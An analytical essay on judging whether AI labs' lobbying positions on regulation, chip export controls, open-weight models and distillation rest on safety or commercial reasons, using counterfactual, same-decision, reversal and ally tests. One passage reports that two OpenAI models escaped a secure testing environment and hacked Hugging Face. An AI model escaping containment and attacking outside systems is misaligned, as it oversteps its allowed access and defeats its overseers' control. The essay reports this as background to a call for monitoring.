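A lab can give different reasons, or ask different audiences for different things, without misleading anyone. It may have learned something new, be responding to a different bill, or be bargaining. It may also support a law in public while quietly trying to fix the law's faults, since open criticism could help people who want no law at all. Critics tend to ignore these explanations, while a lab's defenders may accept whichever one fits. Anyone who offers one should say what other evidence we would expect to see if it were true.

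| Explanation | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The change follows an event with a date, concerns the same danger and reaches every audience | The lab changed before the event, or only where its old view had become unpopular |
| A different bill | Objections to particular clauses, and support for bills without them | Objections that apply equally to a bill the lab supports |
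| Ordinary bargaining | Demands shrink and the lab accepts the deal, but its factual claims stay the same | The lab changes its account of the danger, or keeps fighting after winning |
| Tact about a flawed law | Private requests fix specific faults and keep the protection | Private requests remove protection and put nothing in its place |
| Pretext | New reasons for an old position, contradictory claims, or a search for reasons after the decision | The reason leads the lab to accept costs or give up advantages |

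Bargaining is the easiest of these excuses to apply too broadly. A negotiator can ask for ten amendments and hope to get five, but bargaining wouldn't justify telling one committee that a model is dangerous and another that it is safe.

### The EU papers

Perrigo compared OpenAI's private lobbying in 2022 with Altman's public calls for regulation in 2023. This mixes the two comparisons, because both the audience and the date changed. OpenAI's explanation relied on the dates. A spokesperson said policymakers had asked for the company's views in September 2022, that it had commented on the draft as it stood then, and that the law had since "evolved substantially" while the company spoke publicly about AI's growing capabilities.

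This is plausible. The 2022 paper was partly about GPT-3, and someone could consistently think that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that much stronger models would need a licence. By June 2023 OpenAI also supported a separate category in the Act for "foundation models", which carried some duties but fewer than the high-risk category. We would expect that support whether OpenAI was responding to new evidence or bargaining.

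Not all of OpenAI's requests fit the idea that it was being tactful about a flawed law. It asked to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long assessment, which would fix a real fault. But it also wanted to drop an amendment that would have made AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work. It suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead, which would at least have left some protection in place.

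The request to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category fits OpenAI's stated safety reasoning less well. In place of the high-risk rules, OpenAI mainly described its own safeguards, which it could change at any time. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". A Commission source also told Perrigo that when OpenAI's staff met officials in June 2022, they didn't say what good regulation would look like. The papers show that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for itself in 2022, but not that it was saying the opposite in public at the time.

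### From SB 1047 to SB 53

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and now describes itself as a supporter of SB 53, which asks for less. The lighter requirements don't explain the change well, because OpenAI's stated objection in 2024 was to states regulating frontier models, and that would apply to SB 53 too. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's safety goal but argued that this regulation belonged at the federal level. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter didn't "criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because Kwon did mention the safety protocols and the new state board, but he objected to a state handling them.

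OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A year later Lehane listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but OpenAI supported it only after the legislature had passed it. As in the census case, a researcher should check later accounts of a decision against documents from the time.

In 2026 Lehane explained that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts. This could explain why OpenAI now supports state laws even though it would prefer federal ones, but it doesn't explain the timing. In 2024 Kwon could point to President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that the federal government was already acting. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which made the vacuum larger, yet that August Lehane asked California to accept federal agreements or the EU code in place of its own requirements.

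OpenAI has also used the "patchwork" reason to support opposite requests. Kwon used it against a state bill that would have added duties. In April 2026 another OpenAI employee, Caitlin Niedermeyer, used it while testifying for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In OpenAI's defence, the bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. Still, a company worried mainly about inconsistency should be wary of any state setting its own rules, including rules that favour developers.

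### Licensing and the jump in capabilities

OpenAI's biggest reversal came between Sam Altman's two Senate hearings. In 2023 his "number one" recommendation was a new agency to license powerful AI. In 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before release. New evidence about capabilities can't explain the change, because models had become much more capable, which should have strengthened the argument for licensing.

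New evidence about competition is a better explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and Fortune (2025) reported that the second hearing focused on beating China. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offers a less flattering guess, that Altman wanted to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". If the political mood changes while China stays close behind, Altman would be expected to keep opposing approval requirements under the first explanation and to soften his opposition under the second.

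OpenAI's requests in September 2026 may not support the second guess. The Next Web reported that the company had asked for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which would be a step back towards licensing, but Lehane's essay described such a gate as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. He asked for mandatory testing and independent assessment, and for governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. He didn't say that a regulator should approve each release, so Altman's 2025 objection may still stand.

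OpenAI's appeal to new evidence is much stronger for the other changes in 2026. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month it said Astra had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It then asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, when the escape had happened. The request followed a dated event and addressed the same danger.

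The request could also help OpenAI commercially, since the company said its new safeguards had come at "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" against smaller developers but might also be necessary protections. OpenAI's reasoning about small developers, at least, has been consistent. It wrote in August 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs, and the national rules it sought a year later would still exempt them.

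The endorsements of California bills are weaker evidence of a change of mind. When Lehane announced OpenAI's support, all four bills had passed the legislature and, according to The Next Web, the governor had signed two of them the day before. One bill, SB 813, would have the state designate organisations to assess AI risks, whereas Lehane had written in July that states shouldn't conduct "highly technical reviews". The two positions are compatible if the organisations, rather than the state, do the reviewing. Lehane also acknowledged that he would still prefer a federal system.

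Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of the jump in capabilities. He didn't say which ones. A researcher should ask, because the explanation fits some of the bills much better than others. More capable models are a good reason to reconsider AB 1864, which covers screening orders for synthetic DNA, but a less obvious reason to reconsider SB 1119, which would require parental controls on chatbots.

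## Changing one fact at a time: counterfactual consistency tests

We can't tell from a timeline why Sam Altman stopped asking for licences, because Chinese competition and the political mood both changed between his two Senate hearings. In a counterfactual test, the researcher tries to get round this problem by supposing that one fact was different and the rest stayed the same, then asking what position the lab would take.

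In the simplest case, a lab's support for a policy depends on two facts: whether the danger the lab describes is present (S, for safety) and whether the policy would benefit the lab, including by burdening a rival (I, for interest). The lab's support might depend on S alone or on I alone, or the lab might support the policy if either is true, or only if both are.

| The lab's support depends on | Danger and profit (S and I) | Profit but no danger (I only) | Danger but no profit (S only) |
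|---|---|---|---|
| The danger alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| The profit alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | No | No |

Most disputes about a lab's motives start with the case in the first column, where the danger may well be real and the lab also stands to gain. All four patterns predict support there, so we can't infer the lab's reasons from its support. Each pattern predicts a different pair of answers in the other two columns, so a researcher who could fill in both would know which pattern fits.

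Imagining the danger gone shows whether a lab's support for a policy depends on the safety reason, because a lab that needs the reason would drop the policy. Imagining the profit gone shows whether the safety reason would be enough by itself. A lab can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a lab's staff might want a testing law because they fear biological weapons, while its board pays only for lobbying that makes money. This lab's support depends on the safety reason, but it would do nothing for an equally good law that earned it no money.

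A lab might also support a bill whatever the facts, perhaps because its founder promised a senator that it would. It would then answer yes in every column, as would a lab for which either danger or profit alone is enough. The researcher can distinguish the two by supposing there was neither danger nor profit, in which case only the lab that made the promise would still support the bill.

### When either reason would have been enough

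The usual legal test of causation, called the but-for test, is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 job discrimination case. A fact is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. An outcome can have several such causes. The Court gave the example of a car accident that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. Similarly, if a lab supports a policy only when both danger and profit are present, each is a but-for cause, since removing either would end the lab's support.

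The but-for test fails when either reason alone would be enough for the lab to support the policy. The lab would still support it if we took away only the danger or only the profit, so neither counts as a cause under the test. This problem is called overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates it with two fires that join and burn down a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test, a result courts have found absurd.

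One alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Each fire, together with dry timber and air, was enough to burn the house, but the timber and air alone were not, so each fire was a cause. Likewise, danger and profit can both be real reasons for a lab's support, even if removing just one of them would not end that support.

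The order of events also matters. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, the late fire didn't cause the loss, although it would have been enough to. A safety reason found after the decision can be like the late fire. Suppose a lab decides in January to back a licensing law because it would keep competitors out, and in March its researchers discover a danger that would have convinced the lab by itself. The answer to both counterfactual questions would now be yes, as it would be if the lab had weighed the two reasons together in January. Anyone checking the lab's reasoning needs the dates to tell these cases apart.

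In both cases, the lab's position doesn't depend on the safety reason, because the lab would keep its position without it. Reporting only that would be misleading, because a lab that would support the law for safety reasons alone is in a much better position than one that wouldn't. The report should also say which kind of lab it is.

### The same-decision test

Courts also have to decide what to do when a permissible reason and a forbidden one both contributed to a decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and the station reported the dress code as news. He had also, among other incidents, made an obscene gesture at two students. The school board didn't renew his contract, and the superintendent's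 letter mentioned both the call and the gesture. The Constitution protected the call as free speech, but the board was entitled to object to the gesture.

The trial judge ordered the board to take Doyle back, because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with that reasoning. If the board would have let him go anyway, the judge's rule would have left Doyle better off than if he had never phoned the station. The justices described two steps instead:

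1. The employee shows that the protected conduct was a "motivating factor" in the decision. Doyle had done this.
2. The employer can then show that it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct.

The justices sent the case back because the lower courts hadn't considered the second step, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977)* calls the "same-decision defense".

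A critic would first have to show that profit contributed to a lab's policy request, and the lab would then have to show that it would have made the same request without the profit. It makes sense to put this second burden on the lab because it has the emails and minutes. A lab that succeeds has shown that its safety reason was enough to produce the request, but not that it was necessary, since profit alone might also have been enough. To test whether the safety reason was necessary, the researcher also has to ask whether the lab would have made the request if the danger were absent.

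Critics often stop after showing that a commercial motive was present, which proves little because almost every corporate request has one. The law does sometimes accept that kind of showing. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bostock* that Congress changed the rules in 1991 so that workers can win some discrimination cases by showing that a trait such as sex was a motivating factor, even if it wasn't a but-for cause. Anyone who writes that a lab acted "because of" profit should therefore say whether they mean that profit contributed or that the lab would have acted differently without it.

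### Choosing which fact to change

The best changes affect one reason and leave the other alone. Four are useful for many kinds of policy.

| Fact to change | Example | Which reason it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | Tests show that the models can't help anyone build a weapon | Safety |
| The lab's market rank | The lab is third instead of first | Profit, and possibly safety |
| Who bears the cost | The government pays for the tests | Profit |
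| Where a threshold falls | Only the lab's own models are above it | Profit, and safety if dangerous models fall below it |

It is hard to change only the lab's market rank. A lab that fell from first to third would gain less from a rule that favours the leader, but it might also know less about the danger, because it would no longer see the most capable models first. Changing who pays for a test avoids this problem, since the payer doesn't affect what the test finds. A researcher can also change a foreign competitor's nationality.

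Suppose Lab A wants a law requiring outside tests for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. This compute threshold uses the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to how dangerous a model may be. Lab A says that models above the threshold can help people build biological weapons. Its own largest model took 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, while those of its rivals, Lab B and Lab C, took 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. The tests cost $10 million per model and delay its release. Lab A already runs them, so the law would add expense and delay only for its rivals.

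Both reasons support the threshold as things stand. The table shows what each would lead Lab A to do if one fact changed.

| Changed fact | If safety is the reason | If profit is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models below 10²⁷ turn out to be harmless | Raise the threshold to 10²⁷, which leaves only Lab A covered | Keep it at 10²⁶ |
| The government pays for all the tests, and they delay nobody | Keep supporting the law | Lose interest |
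| Labs B and C already run the tests, and Lab A doesn't | Keep supporting the law | Oppose it |
| Lab A learns to train an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations | Lower the threshold, or base it on what models can do | Leave it alone |

The first two rows are the contrasts from the earlier table. In the second row, the researcher has to remove the delay as well as the expense, because otherwise the law would still slow Lab A's rivals and some of the profit would remain.

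The third row is there because "no profit" can mean either that a law brings the lab no gain or that it costs the lab money. A variation on an example of Kant's illustrates the difference. Kant's shopkeeper doesn't overcharge an inexperienced customer, but only because cheating would be bad for business while there are competitors. In *Kant on Moral Worth*, Simmons (1989) imagines a shopkeeper who also has a sense of duty, and supposes that either motive would have been enough for her to deal fairly. He points out that her sense of duty could be enough when honesty brought no profit and still not be enough when cheating was profitable. Her real principle would then be to act honestly unless cheating is more profitable, and we would discover this only by asking what she would do after cornering the market.

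A lab could have the same kind of principle, sincerely supporting every safety law that costs it nothing but opposing the first one that would cost it $10 million. It would pass the test in the second row and fail the one in the third, so the third is the more demanding test of whether safety comes first. Real cases in which the two interests diverge are better tests still.

The case in the fourth row could happen, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. The law would then miss Lab A's new model while still covering its rivals' older ones. If Lab A is motivated by the danger, we would expect it to be the first to point out the gap.

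### The reversal test

A researcher can also ask why a lab wants to keep a particular threshold. Suppose the law passes with a threshold of 10²⁶. One senator proposes to halve it, and Lab A objects that this would burden small companies. Another proposes to raise it by half, and Lab A objects that this would let dangerous models through. Each objection is reasonable, but together they imply that the existing threshold happens to be about right.

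In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for such situations. They were writing about human enhancement, and had noticed that many people thought it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence. Under their test, someone who rejects a change in both directions has to explain why changing the parameter can't improve matters. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their reasoning is that a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, points from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the current value were one of them.

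Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which people showed this preference. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with much more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

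The test doesn't show that the status quo is wrong, and Lab A could meet the challenge in several ways.

- Changing the number might cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord's example is the United States, which might be right not to adopt the metric system even though few people doubt that it is better.
- The possible harm from a change might be much larger than the possible benefit. This is a good argument only if the lab has considered both, since a change could also turn out better than expected.
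- Whatever process set the number may have been good at finding the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept an argument like this for the size of the human heart, which evolution has adjusted over a long time. A threshold based on test results would have a similar defence, but one that legislators chose because it was round would not.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which deals with the costs and risks of change. Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing, and Lab A opposes both 20 and 40. An equipment shortage then slows the testers down, so the legislature allows them 40 days to do the same amount of work. If Lab A thinks the legislature should keep the 40 days after the shortage ends, and so get more testing than before, it had little reason to oppose 40 days originally. If it wants to go back to 30, its original position passes the test.

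The reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. A lab could easily be right to oppose both a threshold a thousand times higher and one a thousand times lower.

Failing the test shows that a reason is missing, and the next step is to ask the lab for it. It isn't evidence of a profit motive in particular, because Lab A's managers may just be used to the number, or the company may have spent heavily on complying with it. People also use "reversal test" more loosely, to mean checking whether they would accept the same reasoning if it supported the opposite conclusion. A comment on *reversal tests in argument and debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bostrom and Ord meant something narrower. The looser check can also be useful, but a researcher should say which one they applied.

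### How to question a lab

The simplest way to find out what a lab would do in a changed situation is to ask in writing. "Is your position motivated by safety?" is a poor question because every lab will say yes. A better question names a condition and asks what would change. The researcher might send Lab A these:

1. If tests showed that models below 10²⁷ calculations gave no help to someone building a weapon, what threshold would you ask for?
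2. If the government paid for the tests and they delayed nobody, would you still want the law?
3. If your rivals already ran these tests and you didn't, would you still want it?
4. If you could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold, would you ask Congress to cover it?
5. What single finding would make you withdraw your support?

The last question is based on an idea from *Double Crux*, a guide to resolving disagreements. It describes a crux as a belief that another belief depends on, so if you found the first to be false, you would give up the second. If Lab A says its crux is the danger of biological weapons, its answers to the first four questions should be consistent with that.

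The same method works on objections. When a lab says it opposes a bill because the definitions are vague, the researcher can ask whether it would support the bill if they were precise. People often give a reason for refusing that, if addressed, wouldn't change their minds, and a lab that answers "we would need to look at the whole package" hasn't yet given its main objection.

Lab A's rivals and critics should answer these questions too. If Lab C calls the threshold a plot against small competitors, it should have to say whether it would support the threshold if the government paid for its tests. If it would still oppose the threshold, cost wasn't its main objection either.

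Each answer should come in the organisation's own name, with a date. "We would carefully evaluate any new evidence" is not a prediction, so the researcher should ask once more for a number or a yes or no. If the lab doesn't reply, the researcher should record the answer as "unknown".

Old statements can be more useful than new answers, partly because the lab couldn't have known that a researcher would later compare them with its current position. Perhaps Lab A testified three years ago, when it was a small company and all its models were below 10²⁶. If it asked for the same threshold then, that doesn't help its case much, because the law would not have applied to it. But if it argued that a threshold should follow the evidence of danger, and that small companies with dangerous models shouldn't be exempt, it was arguing against its own interest.

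Simmons argues that a shopkeeper who acts honestly out of duty and later becomes corrupt was still acting out of duty at the time. Likewise, a lab that abandons a safety position in 2028 may have held it sincerely in 2026. Findings about a lab's reasons should therefore be dated to the period they cover.

### Whether the answers can be trusted

Lab A's policy staff can see which answers to a hypothetical question would make the company look sincere, and they can easily give those answers. Favourable answers therefore deserve little weight, but unfavourable ones can still be informative.

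Suppose a researcher thinks it is 50% likely that safety is the lab's main reason. Suppose also that 95% of labs for which that is true would give the expected answers, as would 80% of other labs. With these invented figures, the expected answers raise the probability only to 54%, while unexpected answers lower it to 20%.

Specific answers are also worth collecting because the public can later hold the lab to them, even if nobody believes them at first. If Lab A writes that it would accept a law covering only its own models, a legislator can propose one. Suppose that 70% of labs with a safety motive would then keep their word, compared with 20% of other labs. If Lab A kept its word, the probability that it has a safety motive would rise from 50% to 78%.

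Another objection is that facts don't change one at a time. In *Bostock*, the Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination because of sex. It imagined a woman who was also attracted to men, concluded that the employer would have kept her, and held that sex was therefore a cause. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, replies that this changes two facts, because the employee goes from male to female and from gay to heterosexual. One could equally imagine a gay woman, whom the employer would probably have fired too. Krishnamurthi supports the result but thinks the Court's argument for it fails.

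With his colleague Mitchell Berman, he proposed a rule for choosing between such comparisons. When changing one fact forces others to change, the analyst should, where possible, alter less relevant facts rather than ones that probably motivated the decision. This can't settle everything in Lab A's case, because the researcher is still trying to discover the lab's motives. But the researcher can list the suspected reasons in advance, then change one and hold the others fixed. If a less relevant fact also has to change, such as which official runs the tests, it probably won't affect the answer.

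The researcher also has to say what replaces the missing fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who destroys a boat's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns because there isn't one. When we ask what would have happened if she hadn't destroyed it, we could be imagining a working life preserver or one that heavy seas destroyed instead. "Suppose the law didn't profit you" is vague in the same way. "Suppose the government paid for everyone's tests and they delayed nobody" is much clearer, so people who disagree about the answer will at least be imagining the same situation.

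Finally, a company may have no settled view about a situation it has never faced. Its chief executive, lawyers and safety researchers might all answer differently. The table is still useful, because its patterns describe how a company decides. Suppose the safety team cares only about the danger and the commercial team only about profit. If each team can veto a policy, the company will support it only when both reasons are present. If either team can get a policy adopted without the other, the company will support it when either reason is present.

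The researcher can ask who would make the decision, whose agreement they would need and what evidence they would look at. Staff may be able to answer these questions even when they can't predict the outcome. If Lab A says that its threshold follows from test results but nobody there has considered which results would change it, the researcher should report that the lab hasn't yet connected the threshold to the evidence.

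## Would the proposal change if the competitor were an ally?

When AI labs ask the US government to restrict foreign competitors, they nearly always mean Chinese ones. The ally test is whether a lab would want the same restriction if the competitor came from an allied country but was otherwise the same. If Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, were based in Osaka instead, its models would have the same abilities, safeguards and prices, and would take just as many customers from American labs.

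Whether the lab's request should change depends on the reason the lab gave for it.

| Reason for the restriction | If the competitor were an ally, the request should | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could cause a catastrophe | Survive | The danger doesn't depend on where the makers live |
| An authoritarian state could use AI for repression or military advantage | Weaken or disappear | An allied democracy is much less likely to do either |
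| Criminals or hostile states could steal dangerous capabilities, or get them when they spread | Survive in part | They could get them from an ally too, but the ally's police and courts can help |
| A close race could make labs skip safety tests | Survive in part | Companies would still race, but allied governments could agree on common rules |
| The competitor takes the lab's customers | Survive | A lost sale costs the lab just as much |

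The test is most useful when a lab's only stated reason is the risk of authoritarian use. A lab with that concern would change its proposal if the competitor were an ally, while a lab protecting its profits would not. If the proposal would stay the same, the researcher should look for a commercial reason. The test is less useful when the stated reason is misalignment, because a lab motivated by either safety or profit would make the same proposal about an ally. A lab can still fail the test if it warns that misaligned models threaten everyone but wants rules only for Chinese models, since those rules wouldn't address most of the danger it described.

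A request can take a different form for an ally, but it should provide the same amount of protection. For example, the United States might rely on a treaty and joint inspections with Japan where it would rely on a ban with China.

Some American partners, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are autocracies. A lab that cites repression should worry about their access to powerful AI too, so it helps to try the test with a friendly autocracy as well as an allied democracy.

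### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions, and the chipmaker Nvidia wants to sell more.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives four reasons for its position. The Chinese government could use AI to automate repression and strengthen its army. A "neck-and-neck race" could push labs in both countries to release models without proper testing. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Most of the essay is about repression and military power, so we would expect Anthropic to ask for much less if the competitor were an ally.

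| Buyer | What Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|
| China | "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China" (July 2026) |
| Countries between ally and adversary | Review smaller purchases, but allow larger ones where data centres are secure (April 2025) |
| Members of a coalition of democracies | They should "freely share chips" with each other (June 2026) |

The first quotation comes from EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, and the last from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The quotations fit Anthropic's stated reasons. A lab that only wanted to deprive its competitors of chips would want to deprive French competitors too. But this is modest evidence, because Anthropic gives up little by being generous to allies. Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced,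 highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier. Seeing what Anthropic asked for after an allied lab caught up would be more informative.

The request about countries in the middle concerned the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration later dropped. The rule put close allies in Tier 1, adversaries in Tier 3 and most other countries in Tier 2, including Poland, a NATO member. Tier 2 buyers could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended lowering that threshold because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it. The company had made a similar request in March, asking the government to weigh smuggling against trade before choosing a threshold, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on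 Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions* (2025).

A restriction on Poland can pass the ally test because the smuggling argument supports it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the US limited Tier 2 countries because it can't police every buyer and wanted fewer surplus chips that might reach China. That reasoning supports keeping only part of the restriction for allies. Anthropic's request was consistent with this, because Anthropic also wanted Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments.

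One passage in the 2025 document fits the argument about China less well. Anthropic praised the rule for "ensuring the coming AI infrastructure buildout happens in America by American firms". A German data centre run by a German company wouldn't help China repress anyone. Anthropic compared the danger to the loss of solar panel and battery manufacturing. That is an argument for industrial policy, and it would still apply if every competitor were an ally. There may also be a security reason, since the US government can more easily protect data centres at home. The researcher should record this request separately, with its own reason.

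Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argued the opposite to two House committees on 1 December 2026, saying that restricting American suppliers would give the Chinese technology company Huawei a protected home market to grow in. According to EconoTimes, he said the United States had already made this mistake with 5G mobile networks and shouldn't now "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

The same test applies to Nvidia's argument. If Huawei were Korean, losing the market to it would cost Nvidia just as much money but would be a much smaller problem for national security. If security were Nvidia's main concern, we would expect it to accept export limits more readily in that case. Its opposition to the Diffusion Rule doesn't show whether security is its main concern, because Huawei could also have gained customers in the countries the rule restricted.

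A better question for Nvidia is whether it would accept a ban on sales that Huawei couldn't replace. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, Huawei couldn't fill most of the gap a ban would leave. Nvidia's current sales to China are small. Licensed shipments of its H200 chip made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. But Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, so Nvidia has a lot to gain from looser rules.

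Government policy has meanwhile loosened in some places and tightened in others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. In May the bureau confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence for advanced chips even at their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Anthropic similarly refuses its models to companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they are located, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf.

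Chinese labs can also rent chips in other countries. Anthropic complained in May that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this gap, as Parekh noted in *'Old Dogs, New Tricks' in AI* (2026). A day later Singapore was seeking "trusted access" to advanced chips, according to AFP's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026).

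Singapore is a good real-world case for the ally test. If Anthropic's concern is Chinese access to chips, it should support selling them to Singapore once Singapore can show that Chinese labs aren't using them. How strict that proof should be depends on how many chips leak, which is in dispute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, while EconoTimes reported that the House inquiry had not established any diversion.

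### Chinese and allied open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called this a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

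Two other releases provide real cases for the ally test. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The chairs' recommended ban applies to Chinese models, so it would not cover Large 4, and the chairs want more models like Ergo. Whether this distinction makes sense depends on why Chinese models are a risk.

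| Possible reason for a ban | Kimi (Chinese) | Large 4 (French) | Ergo (American) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile government could influence how the model behaves | Applies | Hardly applies | Doesn't apply |
| Companies would find the model hard to replace in a crisis | Applies | Applies less | Hardly applies |
| Anyone can remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Applies if it is capable enough | Applies if it is capable enough | Applies if it is capable enough |

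The chairs' position makes sense if they are worried about hostile influence or dependence, but little sense if they are mainly worried about misuse, because a terrorist can download a French or American model as easily as a Chinese one.

Anthropic does cite misuse, reporting that under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The missing safeguards are a good reason to worry about DeepSeek's model, but Anthropic should be just as worried about Large 4 or Ergo if they were as capable and complied as often.

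Anthropic's proposed rules mostly pass this test. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed testing and reporting duties for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The criteria don't include nationality. A small company could publish a dangerous model and have no duties under these rules, which is a gap, but it also makes it unlikely that the rules were designed to burden small open-weight competitors.

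Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models altogether. Amodei denied this in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". If Anthropic names a dangerous capability in a Chinese model and asks the government to act, a researcher can check whether it asks for the same when Mistral or Amazon releases a model with that capability.

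A lab with a purely commercial motive would worry about cheap substitutes, so it should object to Amazon's Ergo about as much as to a Chinese model at the same price. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A lab worried about misuse should focus more on what the models can do. By that measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro may deserve more attention than Ergo because it did better on two coding tests, although neither test measured how well the models carry out cyberattacks.

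The check is different for OpenAI. The national rules it asked for in September would reportedly exempt open-weight models. If it also backed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, it could defend the ban by citing hostile influence or dependence, but not misuse.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that the practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

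Anthropic had been asking for action before the advisory appeared. In *2028* it called distillation by Chinese labs "systematic industrial espionage" and asked for a "legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal" and for measures to punish the Chinese labs responsible. The essay doesn't mention any American or allied company that does the same.

Not all objections to distillation depend on China. The objection that copying helps the Chinese army should weaken if the copier is an ally. The objection that the copied model lacks the original's safeguards should hold wherever the copier is based. The complaint that a competitor benefits from someone else's investment applies equally to an American start-up, which would save just as much money by copying. This last complaint is commercial, though it may still be reasonable.

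The test may therefore give different results for labs' contracts and their lobbying. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their limits on using their outputs to train other companies' models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. If the limits bind American customers too, the labs do object to domestic distillation, at least in their contracts. But in *2028*, Anthropic asked the government to punish Chinese labs in particular. A lab could reasonably sue an American copier and ask for government help only against a Chinese one, which is much harder to sue. A lab that gives this reason should want the same help against a copier in any country where it couldn't enforce a judgment.

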